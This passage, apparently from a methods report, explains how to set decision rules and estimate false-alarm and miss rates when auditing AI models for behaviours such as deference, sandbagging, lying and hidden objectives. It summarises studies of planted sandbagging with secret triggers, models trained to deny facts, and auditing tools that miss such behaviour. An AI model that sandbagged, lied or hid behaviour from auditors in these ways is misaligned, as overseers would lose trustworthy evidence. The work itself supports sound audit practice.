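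The plan should also specify what happens after an inconclusive result. For example, a company could decide not to release the model until a larger audit has cleared it. The developer would then gain nothing from an undersized audit. For evaluators who can't ask enough questions, Singh suggests declaring a wider margin or reporting the difference without claiming equivalence. The wider margin is legitimate only if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the result.

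### Changed rules and repeated looks

Even a preregistered rule can leave room for interpretation, as Singh's own audit shows. The protocol set a margin of 2 points but also mentioned the claim's own margin, if the claim stated one. Singh first found that 1 of 12 claims rested on too few questions. After rereading the protocol, Singh used the largest difference each source reported as that source's margin, and the count rose to five. It fell to four when Singh excluded one claim for another reason, and this figure stayed public for ten days. Singh then concluded that a measured difference is not a margin and returned to 2 points for every claim, which gave 1 of 11.

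Readers can follow these changes because Singh never edits the frozen protocol and instead adds each change at the end as a dated amendment. Each amendment includes a note on whether Singh had already seen results.

In another part of the same study, the decision rule worked as intended. Singh tested whether the ranking of two compression methods depends on the random sample of text used to calibrate them. The protocol defined the possible outcomes as supported, disconfirmed and inconclusive. One way to meet the standard for supported was for the ranking to reverse in at least three of eight combinations of model and test. Four combinations were ready early, but Singh waited for all eight and applied the rule once. The ranking reversed in five, so the hypothesis counted as supported.

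Waiting for the complete data matters because each earlier look is another opportunity to reach a verdict by chance. If an auditor calculates a 95% interval at five equally spaced points during data collection, the probability that at least one misses the true difference is about 14%, not 5%. An auditor who stops at the first flag will therefore raise too many false alarms.

Adding prompts after an inconclusive result is still reasonable if the auditor plans for it. If the plan is to check the result twice, using a 97.5% interval each time keeps the total risk at or below 5%. Alternatively, the auditor can run a new set of prompts and apply the rule to those alone. In either case, the record should state how many times anyone calculated the label, including in pilots and abandoned runs.

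When an auditor departs from the plan, a short entry can give readers enough information to judge the change. The example assumes that the invented audit's original plan specified the uncorrected interval.

| Deviation record | Entry (invented audit) |
|---|---|
| Original rule | 2 March: flag if the 95% interval, with outputs treated as independent, lies above 5 points |
| Change | 20 March: correct the interval for clustering by prompt |
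| Reason | Completions for the same sheet are not independent |
| Results already seen | All counts and the original label |
| Label under the original rule | Flagged (5.6 to 14.7 points) |
| Label under the changed rule | Inconclusive (3.4 to 17.0 points) |

The corrected label should be the main one here, because the original interval was too narrow to be called a 95% interval. The correction is also easier to trust because it weakened the auditor's finding. If the auditor had instead switched to the paired interval of 5.1 to 14.9 points after seeing "inconclusive", readers would have good reason to want the flag confirmed on new prompts.

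## False alarms and misses for one checkpoint and for many

An auditor can apply a sound decision rule correctly and still mislabel a checkpoint. A *false alarm* is a flag on a checkpoint that lacks the target behaviour, and a *miss* is a "not flagged" label on a checkpoint that has it. Readers need to know how often the audit makes each mistake to decide how far to trust a label. They can't estimate these rates from the 800 requests in the invented audit, because all the requests went to one checkpoint.

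### Errors at three levels

An audit can go wrong at the level of a completion, a prompt or the whole checkpoint. In the invented audit, the scorer misreads a completion if it counts "this total is not correct" as an approval. A prompt can mislead the auditor if, for example, its expense sheet rounds every amount to whole euros, because the planted error could then be a rounding difference. A model could reasonably approve that sheet, so its approvals are weak evidence of deference even when scored correctly. The audit is wrong about the checkpoint if it flags a model that doesn't defer to accountants.

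A good deal of checking can miss a misleading prompt. *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 language models on medical physics calculations, such as how thick the walls around a radiotherapy machine should be. After the runs, Nusrat compared the shielding questions with the professional report they were based on. The questions misstated one of the report's rules and did not specify another factor, and 12 answers that the grader had marked wrong followed the report. The grader had followed its instructions exactly, so testing the grader alone would not have revealed the problem.

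Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, found a similar fault in multiple-choice questions that other researchers had used to study lying. A language model flagged 20% of the official answers as wrong and another 10% of the questions as having several correct answers, an ambiguous one or none. Manual spot checks suggested a comparable error rate. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to be lying.

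The accuracy of an audit is different from its scorer's agreement with human readers. If the effect is large, every label may be correct even though the scorer misreads 3% of completions. Bad prompts can also produce wrong labels when the scorer reads every completion correctly.

The accuracy of an audit also differs from the accuracy of its individual prompts. Cooney and colleagues asked several models 11 yes-or-no questions about *sandbagging*, which means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. Five of the models were ordinary releases that did not sandbag.

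| Clean model | False admissions in 11 questions |
|---|---:|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 |

For Llama 3.3 70B, 3 of 11 questions (27%) gave a false positive. This is a per-question rate for one model, not the share of clean models that an audit would flag, which depends on the decision rule. If one admission is enough for a flag, the audit raises a false alarm on two of the five models, but if the rule requires admissions on more than half of the questions, it flags only Llama 3.1 8B. With only five models, two false alarms are compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere between 5% and 85%.

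Wording can also change the answer. On another list of questions, Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" when asked whether it had a hidden objective and "no" when asked whether it had a secret one.

### One checkpoint is one observation

Suppose the auditor runs the invented audit on a checkpoint known to be clean and gets no approvals in 400 independent completions. The formula for zero events gives a 95% upper bound of 0.75% on this checkpoint's approval rate. The audit has also labelled one clean checkpoint correctly, and the same formula applies to that result, but with one observation instead of 400.

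| Result | Observations | 95% upper bound | What the bound describes |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| No approval in 400 completions | 400 | 0.75% | How often this checkpoint approves faulty sheets |
| No false alarm on 1 clean checkpoint | 1 | 95% | How often the audit flags clean checkpoints |
| No false alarm on 3 clean checkpoints | 3 | 63% | The same |
| No false alarm on 40 clean checkpoints | 40 | 7.2% | The same |
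| No false alarm on 59 clean checkpoints | 59 | 5.0% | The same |

A 95% upper bound on the false-alarm rate is correct even though the audit has just given the right answer, because an audit that wrongly flagged 95% of clean checkpoints would still pass a clean one 5% of the time. Sending that checkpoint another 10,000 requests would not lower the bound.

The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert named the underlying mistake *pseudoreplication* in 1984. If a researcher fertilises one pond, leaves another alone and takes 500 water samples from each, the samples measure the difference between the two ponds precisely. They can't show that fertiliser caused it, because only one pond was treated and the two may have differed anyway. Counting the 500 samples from each pond as 500 tests of the fertiliser is pseudoreplication.

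The *unit of analysis*, the thing that counts as one independent observation, therefore depends on the claim. As with the intervals for a rate, the unit is the completion for a claim about a fixed set of prompts and the prompt for a claim about new prompts. For a claim about how often the audit is right, the unit is the checkpoint.

The decision rule in the invented audit limits the risk of a wrong flag to 2.5%, but only for wrong flags caused by chance. If adding any sentence, whatever it says, makes a model approve more faulty sheets, the audit will wrongly flag the model for deferring to accountants in nearly every repetition. More completions would make the wrong flag even more likely.

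*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (Liu and Yang, 2026) shows how repeated runs can make a sample look larger than it is. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited 32 statistical models that predict outcomes for stroke patients. These are not language models, but the auditor could see only their predictions. Liu and Yang had planted a flaw in 24 of the models, for example by reversing the effect of a known risk factor, and had left the other 8 clean. GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models.

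GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in all three runs on 23 of the 24 models and in none of the three runs on the other. The intraclass correlation was therefore 1, and the 72 runs gave only as much information as 24 independent observations, so Liu and Yang give a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. Treating all 72 runs as independent would have given 88% to 99%. The missed flaw was the weakest of the planted reversals, so the detection rate applies to flaws about as large as those in this study. GPT-6 Astra would probably miss subtler flaws more often.

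GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 runs on the eight clean models. Only three runs listed none, so at least seven of the eight models had a problem listed at least once. An auditor who flagged every model with a listed problem would have flagged almost all of the flawed models, but also almost all of the clean ones.

Counting the listed problems would not have helped identify flawed models, because runs on clean models listed more of them (17.3 on average) than runs on flawed models (10.0). The number depended heavily on the type of model, from 1.5 per run for logistic regressions to 22.5 for a type whose predictions naturally change in steps. When GPT-6 Astra found a real flaw, it nearly always listed it first. But the list for a clean model also has a first item, so a user who doesn't already know whether the model is flawed can't tell from the list.

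Some complaints about clean models described something real. Liu and Yang checked the reports by program, and across all models, 60% of the checkable ones failed. Most of the failures described steps that were in the model but were smaller than the check required. A later analysis found no trace in the model of 15% of the checkable reports. Whether the audit raised a false alarm on a clean model depends on how serious a problem has to be, so the record needs to state that threshold before anyone counts false alarms.

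### Checkpoints that share a recipe

Forty clean checkpoints count as 40 observations only if they are independent, but checkpoints often have a common origin. In the questions about sandbagging, the two models that made false admissions were both from Meta's Llama family. If ten more models had been tested, the number of further false alarms might well have been ten if they were all Llama models and zero if they were all Gemma models.

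*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a company that sells automated scoring can detect that someone has trained a model on its scores. The scorer raises or lowers a score by up to 5 points out of 100 according to a harmless feature of the answer, such as whether the last paragraph of a solution begins with "Therefore" or "So". A model trained on these marked scores picks up the preference, and an auditor can then look for it by querying the model. The audit detected all 8 checkpoints trained on marked scores and flagged none of 40 control checkpoints from other model families.

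The bounds depend greatly on what counts as one observation. The 8 marked checkpoints came from two settings, each with its own base model and hidden pattern. The four checkpoints within a setting differed only in their random training seed. The 40 controls were 20 Qwen models in one setting and 20 Llama models in the other, and each group shared a base model, data and training procedure.

| Result | One observation is | Number | One-sided 95% bound |
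|---|---|---:|---:|
| No false alarms | A checkpoint | 40 | False-alarm rate at most 7.2% |
| No false alarms | A group of controls with one base model | 2 | False-alarm rate at most 78% |
| All marked models detected | A checkpoint | 8 | Detection rate at least 69% |
| All marked models detected | A setting | 2 | Detection rate at least 22% |

The effective number of independent controls lies between the two counts. Retraining can change a model's behaviour a great deal, as the 20 checkpoints of Feng and colleagues showed, so 20 runs of one recipe provide more evidence than one. The design effect indicates roughly how much more. If the intraclass correlation were 0.2 within each group of 20 controls, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 40 controls would then be equivalent to about eight independent ones, and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be about 30%. The data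 can't show what the correlation is because no control raised an alarm.

Li and colleagues have stronger evidence for models that resemble the audited ones. In each setting, they trained 100 unmarked reference models with the same base model, data and training budget as the marked ones, and they flag a model only if its score exceeds all 100. A new unmarked model from the same recipe would do so about once in 101 cases. That guarantee does not cover a suspect model from another company, which would come from a different recipe. In one setting, the hidden pattern consisted of four habits with two options each, including quotation marks and the "Therefore" or "So" ending. If both options were equally common across the industry and the habits were independent, one innocent model in 16 would match all four and might be flagged. Controls from several developers, trained on different data, would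 test this better than more controls from one recipe.

A collection of planted checkpoints can have the same weakness. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models by giving Llama 3.3 70B each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in four different ways. An investigator language model then examined each model 16 times with each set of tools. This makes 896 investigations per set of tools, but they cover only 56 checkpoints, 14 behaviours and one base model.

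The results varied so much with the training method that an overall rate is a poor summary. With the best set of tools, the investigator identified the hidden behaviour in 58.0% of runs. It succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of models that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it. The four groups are equally large, so the average for the two that had learned from example conversations must be about 31%. The 58.0% therefore depends partly on the mix of training methods that Sheshadri and colleagues chose.

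The behaviour being tested mattered just as much. Using only ordinary chat, the investigator recognised a model's excessive concern for animals in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users in only 17 of 64. A prediction of how the investigator would do on a fifteenth behaviour would rest on 14 observations, one for each behaviour tested.

These runs can't provide a false-alarm rate because all 56 models have a hidden behavior. The investigator must also submit ten guesses in each run, and the run counts as a success if any guess is right. It would presumably also submit ten guesses on an ordinary model, all of them wrong.

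### Clean models that look suspicious

The choice of clean checkpoints affects the false-alarm rate as much as their number does. An audit is unlikely to raise false alarms on unmodified models. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic built clean models meant to provoke them.

One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged by imitating a weaker model unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. The other three were benign but odd. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning. Yew was a small model padded with layers that do nothing, so it looked like a large model with suspiciously poor results. A second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers. It could examine the models' internal states but relied mainly on reading transcripts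 and trying prompts.

The investigators labelled one model out of five correctly. They flagged Oak, one of the two sandbaggers, but named Cedar, the other, as the only model fit for deployment. They also flagged all three benign models, each with more than 90% confidence. In a later phase, they were allowed to retrain the models and labelled two correctly. They flagged Cedar and cleared Maple, but lost confidence in their case against Oak and still suspected Baobab and Yew, the other two benign models.

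Three false alarms on three independent models would be compatible with any false-alarm rate above 37%, not only 100%. These three models were also built to deceive, so they don't represent the clean models an auditor normally meets. One detection in two sandbaggers leaves the detection rate almost unknown (the 95% interval runs from 1% to 99%). The same few people also judged all five models under the same time limit. They ran out of time before retraining Yew, and a later analysis suggests that retraining would probably have cleared it. Taylor and colleagues state that ten models, including five from a practice round, and a single team of investigators can't support quantitative detection rates.

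The game does show how false alarms arise. Odd transcripts made benign models look guilty, which a panel of ordinary models would not have shown. Direct questions might have made Yew look guiltier, because it was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the model that made six false admissions. A record should report such difficult controls separately from ordinary ones, since a combined false-alarm rate would depend on how many of each the auditor included.

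Calling a model "clean" also requires evidence. Taylor and colleagues required that a benign model's score fall no more than 5 percentage points below that of the model it was made from. They left out a hacking test for Baobab and Maple because training the odd behaviours into these models had lowered their scores by about ten points, and nobody could rule out sandbagging on that test. Auditors who use an ordinary commercial model as a clean control face a harder problem, because they can't compare it with an unmodified original. If the audit itself is their only evidence that the model is clean, the model can't serve as a control for that audit.

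### Planted behaviours and natural ones

To count misses, an auditor needs checkpoints known to have the target behaviour, which usually means training it into them. This training doesn't always work. In the preregistered screen that Kane and colleagues ran on 13 models from AuditBench, six didn't show their planted behaviour strongly enough to pass. An audit that doesn't flag such a model may be correct. The record should therefore state how often each trained checkpoint showed the behaviour on separate prompts, so that readers can tell whether the audit missed the behaviour or the training failed to produce it.

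A planted behaviour may also differ in kind from a natural one. Cooney and colleagues define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. They reviewed seven families of specially trained models and found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. A model trained to deny something may only have learned to produce the denial, in which case a method that doesn't flag it as lying has not missed a lie.

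Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models that mention the hidden fact in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. They compared the performance of four lie detectors on these models and on models that were only told to lie. The figures are medians of *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing gives 0.50.

| Detector | Lying on instruction | Trained to lie |
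|---|---:|---:|
| Probe of internal states during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe of internal states after the question "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities of answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

These three detectors need more than black-box access, but any audit method can work well when a behaviour is produced one way and do no better than chance when it is produced another way. Nobody has measured how performance changes between trained lies and lies that emerge unplanned in ordinary training, and there is no reason to assume that this change is smaller.

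The fourth detector, a language model that reads the written reasoning, reached 0.82 on the trained models. It had an advantage, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the hidden belief. Any panel of checkpoints has a similar problem, because someone has to confirm, by some form of detection, that a checkpoint has the behaviour before including it as a positive case. The panel's miss rate therefore excludes behaviours that no known method can confirm.

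This selection makes an audit look better than it is, but planting behaviours can also make it look worse. Taylor and colleagues point out that sandbagging deliberately trained into a model may be harder to detect than sandbagging that arises by accident. They also warn that models with a secret trigger may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag for other reasons. Since the direction of the error is unknown, the auditor can't correct the detection rate and can only state which behaviours it refers to, for example "behaviours planted by training on example conversations".

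### How many flags are right

A reader who sees a flag wants to know the probability that it is correct. Statisticians call this the *positive predictive value*. It depends on the audit's sensitivity (here the share of checkpoints with the behaviour that the audit flags), on its false-alarm rate and on the *prevalence*, the share of checkpoints that have the behaviour in the first place:

positive predictive value = sensitivity × prevalence / (sensitivity × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

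If an audit has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 2% of checkpoints have the behaviour, the expected results for 1,000 checkpoints are as follows.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Has the behaviour | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Lacks the behaviour | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 flags are right, or about 25%. The audit rarely flags a clean checkpoint, but clean checkpoints outnumber those with the behaviour 49 to 1, so most of the flags are false. A flag still raises the probability of the behaviour from 2% to 25%, which is a good reason to investigate but not to accuse anyone. If the prevalence were 10%, 64% of flags would be right, and if it were 50%, 94% would be.

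Nusrat does the same arithmetic for language models that check a colleague's medical physics calculations, with a calculation as the unit instead of a checkpoint. Half of the calculations in the test contained an error. Shown only the colleague's result, Claude Sonnet 5.5 detected 99% of the errors and raised false alarms on 11% of the correct results, so about 90% of its alarms were right. If only 1% of the calculations were wrong, as might be true in a clinic, about 9% of its alarms would be right. This 9% was the highest figure among the seven weaker checkers, which include Claude Sonnet 5.5.

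The five strongest checkers would do better, with estimates from 20% to 100%, but the lower confidence bounds on those estimates ranged from only 10% to 28%. Each checker judged at most 150 correct results, so even one that raised no false alarms could have a true false-alarm rate of 2% or more. At a prevalence of 1%, that rate would produce more false alarms than real ones.

The same uncertainty affects audits of checkpoints, usually far more severely. If an audit with a sensitivity of 80% has raised no false alarms on 40 independent clean checkpoints, its false-alarm rate may be anywhere from 0% to 7.2%. At a prevalence of 2%, the share of its flags that are correct could then be between 18% and 100%. If the audit had been tested on only three clean checkpoints, again with no false alarms, the lower end would be about 2.5%, barely above the prevalence.

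Test panels hide this problem because they contain so many positive cases. Two of the five models in the sandbagging game had the target behaviour, as did 24 of the 32 clinical models and all 56 models in AuditBench. The share of flags that are correct on such a panel won't hold for a population in which the behaviour is rare. Sensitivity and the false-alarm rate hold up better if the panel otherwise resembles the population.

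For most behaviours, nobody knows the prevalence, so the auditor can give the predictive value for several assumed prevalences, as above, and let readers choose. An auditor who already had grounds for suspicion, such as user complaints, can justify assuming a higher prevalence than one who screens every new release, and should state those grounds in the record.

Running the same audit again after a flag may add very little information. GPT-6 Astra gave the same verdict on a planted flaw in all three runs, and a false alarm caused by something odd about a model will probably recur too. A different test is more useful. Suppose a second method also has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, and its mistakes are independent of the original audit's. If it also flags the checkpoint, the probability that the checkpoint has the behaviour rises from 25% to 84%. The probability stays at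 25% if the second method always repeats the first one's mistakes.

### Wording the claim

Most auditors will have no panel, or only a small one. To get the upper bound on the false-alarm rate down to 5%, the auditor in the invented audit would need 59 independent clean checkpoints, or 47,200 requests. A bound of 1% would take 299 checkpoints. Sending fewer requests to each checkpoint wouldn't help, because the error rates apply only to an audit of the same size. A smaller audit would have wider intervals and more often end in "inconclusive".

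An audit that labelled 59 clean checkpoints "inconclusive" would have raised no false alarms but demonstrated nothing. The same is true of an audit that never flags anything, so a false-alarm rate is of little use without the detection rate.

The sentences in the table are for auditors who have tested the invented audit on a small panel of checkpoints whose status is known. An auditor without such a panel should write that the audit's error rates are unknown.

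| Result (invented) | Overclaiming version | Defensible version |
|---|---|---|
| One false alarm | "The audit has a false-alarm rate of 100%." | "The audit flagged the only clean checkpoint we tested. It can therefore raise false alarms, but one checkpoint does not show how often. The result is compatible with any rate above 5%." |
| One miss | "The audit cannot detect deference to authority." | "The audit did not flag a checkpoint that we had trained to defer to accountants and that did so on 30% of separate prompts. It can miss this planted behaviour at this strength. One checkpoint does not show how often, or whether the audit would miss a natural form of the behaviour." |
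| A small panel: no false alarms on three clean checkpoints, and flags on both planted ones | "Across 4,000 requests, the audit was 100% accurate." | "The audit labelled all five checkpoints correctly. Even if they were independent, the false-alarm rate could be as high as 63% and the detection rate as low as 22%. All five share a base model, so the evidence is weaker than these bounds suggest." |

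## The complete record and how it compares with existing guidance

An auditor who follows all the advice above will have far more material than most readers want. The record therefore needs a short summary and a machine-readable file that other people's software can use to repeat the calculations. The proposed division below puts an item in the summary if a reader could draw the wrong conclusion without it.

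| Field | What the summary must show | What can sit in the file |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor and access | Who did the audit, who paid for it, conflicts of interest | Terms of access, working time, budget |
| System | Model, version, provider, dates | Sampling settings, system prompt, safeguards, identity and change tests |
| Plan | Target behaviour, conditions, number of prompts and of completions per prompt | Exact prompts, sorting rules, retry policy, all planned comparisons, date of the plan |
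| Counts by condition | Requested, valid, malformed, refused and missing | Final status of each completion, log of attempts |
| Rates | Numerator and denominator of each main rate, and what a refusal counts as | Rates under other treatments |
| Intervals | Interval for the main result, and worst-case bounds if they could change the conclusion | Formula, unit of analysis, code |
| Diagnostics | Any control that failed or that the auditor left out | Result of every control, scorer errors in each condition |
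| Label and rule | Label and threshold | Full rule, its date, reason for the threshold |
| Scope of the claim | Endpoint, dates and type of prompt; error rates of the audit, or "unknown" | Results for each checkpoint of known status |
| Deviations | Any change that altered the label | Every change, with its date and what the auditor had already seen |
| Files kept | Where readers can get them | List of files, with access conditions |

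The next table fills in these fields for the invented audit. The model's name, test dates, settings and control results were invented for this table.

| Field | Entry (invented audit) |
|---|---|
| Auditor and access | A consumer organisation, at its own expense; ordinary paid access; no ties to the developer |
| System | Model M, version M-0301, through the developer's own interface, 9 to 12 March; temperature 1.0; limit of 1,024 output tokens; no system prompt; safeguards unknown; no change detected between the first and last day |
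| Plan | Does the model approve faulty expense sheets more often if the user says an accountant has approved them? 100 sheets, two conditions, four completions each; at most four attempts; plan dated 2 March |
| Counts with the cue | 400 requested = 320 valid + 24 malformed + 48 refused + 8 missing |
| Counts without the cue | 400 requested = 380 valid + 8 malformed + 8 refused + 4 missing |
| Rates over valid outputs | 48/320 = 15.0% with the cue, 19/380 = 5.0% without |
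| Rates over requested completions | 48/400 = 12.0% with the cue, 19/400 = 4.75% without |
| Intervals | Difference over valid outputs: 10.0 points, 95% interval 3.4 to 17.0, for new sheets, assuming ρ = 0.5. Worst-case bounds with refusals unknown: 2.25 to 27.25 points, or −4.7 to 35.2 with sampling error |
| Diagnostics | Positive control passed: 29 approvals in 30 answers. Negative control: not run. Scorer correct on 38 of 40 approvals and 97 of 100 rejections, with both conditions pooled |
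| Label and rule | Inconclusive. Flag if the whole interval for the difference over valid outputs is above 5 points; clear if it is all below. A 5-point difference would mean 50 extra false approvals in 1,000 faulty sheets |
| Scope of the claim | This endpoint on these dates, for sheets written in the same way. False-alarm and miss rates unknown |
| Deviations | 20 March, after seeing all results: corrected the interval for clustering. The original rule gave "flagged" |
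| Files kept | Results file and code public; prompts and raw outputs on request |

Readers can find the audit's weak points in this record without asking the auditor. Nobody tested whether an unrelated extra sentence has the same effect as the accountant's approval. The auditor also checked the scorer on both conditions together, so readers can't tell whether the scorer made more errors when the cue was present.

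A summary for the public needs less than a page:

> We tested whether Model M (version M-0301) approves faulty expense sheets more readily when the user says that an accountant has already approved them. We sent each of 100 sheets four times with that sentence and four times without it. The model approved the sheet in 48 of 320 usable answers with the sentence (15%) and in 19 of 380 without it (5%). The difference is 10 points, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 17.0. With the sentence, the other 80 requests produced 48 refusals, 24 unreadable answers and 8 missing answers. Without it, the other 20 produced 8 refusals, 8 unreadable answers and 4 missing answers. The lack of usable answers to these requests and chance could together account for the whole difference. Our threshold was 5 points, so the result is inconclusive. Our original rule would have flagged the model, but we corrected an error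 in it after seeing the data. We did not test whether other added sentences have the same effect, and we don't know how often this audit wrongly flags or clears a model. The result applies to the developer's own service from 9 to 12 March. We paid for the audit ourselves and have no ties to the developer.

### One row for each requested completion

The most useful part of the file is a table with 800 rows, one for each requested completion. A row might read: sheet 17, with the cue, completion 3, four attempts, valid, finish reason "stop", verdict "incorrect". Anyone can recalculate the counts, rates and bounds from these rows.

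An auditor can also use the rows to replace assumptions with estimates. The record above comes from an invented audit with no rows, so it assumes an intraclass correlation of 0.5 and doesn't use the pairing of the sheets. A real auditor would estimate the correlation and the effect of the pairing from the data, and the label could depend on the result.

Auditors can use existing software to produce part of the file. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, logs the settings for every run, the full conversation and score for each test item, and any error. It also records why the model stopped writing, with separate codes for the token limit and a content filter, but these codes don't identify refusals written as ordinary text. Its common scoring functions report a standard error with the average score.

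Every Eval Ever is a shared format that puts evaluation results from Inspect and other tools into one JSON structure, so that people can compare them. It can store a standard error or confidence interval with a score, and a companion file can hold the individual answers. With either format, the auditor would have to add the four-way status, the decision rule and the label.

*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) proposes a third format, a one-page JSON file for tests of *agents*, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser. The file has separate counts for refusals, endless loops, tool errors, faults in the test environment, time-outs and wrong final results. It has no count for malformed answers, and it gives the main result as a single number without an interval.

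### What existing guidance asks for

The closest thing to an official US standard is AI 800-2, a draft that NIST released on January 30, 2026, inviting comments until March 31. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft covers automated tests with a fixed set of questions, from defining the objective to reporting the results.

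Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the draft's guidance on reporting. The draft covers uncertainty and separates the randomness in a model's answers from the variation between test questions. It recommends that evaluators qualify their claims and consider publishing results for each question alongside the averages. It treats the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to report the variation between repeated runs of each task, and worst-case results as well as averages. They argue that transcripts are necessary for judging safety. In one customer-service test, transcripts showed that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model, which the final scores could not have shown.

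*Best Practice*, a July 2026 document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the draft version. It recommends that evaluators keep complete logs of both the tested model and any judge model, together with the model version, provider, code version and settings. Evaluators should label each log as coming from a debugging run, a development run or the final test, which would show readers how many attempts preceded a result. They should also document whether safeguards were on, report uncertainty and sort failures into systematic categories.

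Much of this also applies to black-box audits of behaviour, but NAAIMES doesn't cover them. It is largely about what models can do and leaves out "propensity evaluations", which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The invented audit is one of these. NAAIMES also excludes the interpretation of results and tests of refusal. It mentions refusals as a hidden cause of poor scores, which evaluators can look for with keyword searches or a language model, but it doesn't recommend publishing a count of them.

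Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, sets a more demanding standard for intervals. The standard covers language models that write or check software, and requires a confidence interval for every main result. Reports must also state the number of runs, the stopping rule and the budget. Ortin recommends continuing until the interval is narrow enough, which carries less risk of a false finding than stopping when the result looks significant. But such intervals can still contain the true value less often than their stated confidence level, so Ortin wants readers to assess the stopping rule and the interval together.

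A completed example in the same paper shows what the standard leaves out. Two models repeatedly attempted 164 programming problems. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 93.35% on average (interval 92.94% to 93.76%) in 30 runs, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 7B solved 82.38% (81.88% to 82.87%) in 67 runs. Any output that did not pass all the tests counted as a failure, so a reader can't tell how many of Qwen's failures were wrong programs and how many were refusals, truncated answers or text that was not a program. Ortin had set the temperature to 2.0 to exaggerate random variation, so broken outputs may have been fairly common. The narrow intervals also apply only to these 164 problems.

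*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, has 14 items chosen by a panel of experts, 80 of whom voted in the final round. It covers studies that use language models as tools and studies of the models themselves. It asks for the exact model version, settings, number of runs and prompts, for human validation of outputs, and for disclosure of funding and other ties. One item covers processing after the run, such as filtering out outputs in the wrong format. An author could satisfy that item by writing "we removed malformed answers" without saying how many.

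The table compares four documents that spell out what to report.

| Guidance | Counts of outputs | Refusals | Intervals | Verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAAIMES | Complete logs and categories of failure, but no required totals | Search the logs for them; no required count | Standard errors or intervals | Out of scope |
| Ortin | Number of runs and outputs, but not how many were unusable | No item | Required for every main result | Criteria to weigh, but no single rule |
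| Feuerriegel and colleagues | Number of runs; description of any filtering | No item | No item | No item |
| Moghadasi and Ghaderi | Six types of failure | A separate count | No item | No item |

Existing guidance supports reporting intervals most broadly. It gives much less support to separate counts of malformed, refused and missing outputs, and none of the four sources calls for those counts by condition. This omission matters more in an audit that compares conditions than in a test of ability, because it can hide that one condition lost more outputs than another.

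None of the four prescribes a rule for verdicts, although Ortin advises against a firm conclusion when the interval is compatible with both a meaningful advantage and none, which is close to the label "inconclusive". A standard could require auditors to publish their rule without telling them which one to use. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives a reason to require publication. It treats thresholds and grading logic as part of the evidence that auditors and investigators will need, because evaluation results lead directly to decisions such as releasing or withdrawing a system.

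The first row of the proposed record comes mostly from the audit cards of Staufer and colleagues. These cover the auditors' identity, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, the integrity of the process, and independent review. Staufer and colleagues refer readers to the specialist literature on each kind of evaluation for details of method, so audit cards and a statistical record complement each other.

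Staufer and colleagues also ask auditors to say when a result expires, for example after substantial further training or a change in the system's components. None of the 20 evaluation reports they examined included this information. In the invented audit, the label should expire when the developer changes the model version, the filters or the routing.

In 2025, Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 laws, voluntary norms and company policies and found little guidance for auditors on these questions. Only 8 required or recommended disclosure about the integrity of the process, such as who selected and paid the auditors, and only 2 did so for the auditors' access and resources.

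### How published papers fare

*ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 that evaluated multi-step systems, such as those that run a search and then write an answer. Two people checked each paper for eight items needed to repeat the evaluation, and they agreed fairly well. They found no randomness controls (seeds, sampling method and number of runs) in 75% of the papers and no records of the intermediate steps in 61%. The average paper fully reported 3.2 of the eight items.

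A reader of such a paper often can't tell whether a score comes from one run or from the average of ten. The scores may still be correct, and Pattnayak and Bhatia did not test how the omissions affected results. These papers also describe more complicated systems than a typical black-box audit does, so the percentages may not apply to audits.

Another of their figures deserves less weight. They report that they could reconstruct the evaluation from the published text for 2 of 20 papers, counting a reconstruction as successful only if the paper fully specifies every essential component, including the model. But their table lists the model as fully specified in none of the 20, so by their criterion the number of successes should be zero. The discrepancy doesn't change the general picture, but it shows why a record should include the underlying classifications along with the total.

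Moghadasi and Ghaderi scored 12 well-known papers that introduced tests for language models, giving 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of up to five types of information. The eight papers on agents averaged 0.38, and the four on older question sets averaged 0.66. None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the test. Only 3 of the 12 had a full breakdown of failures, with named categories and counts.

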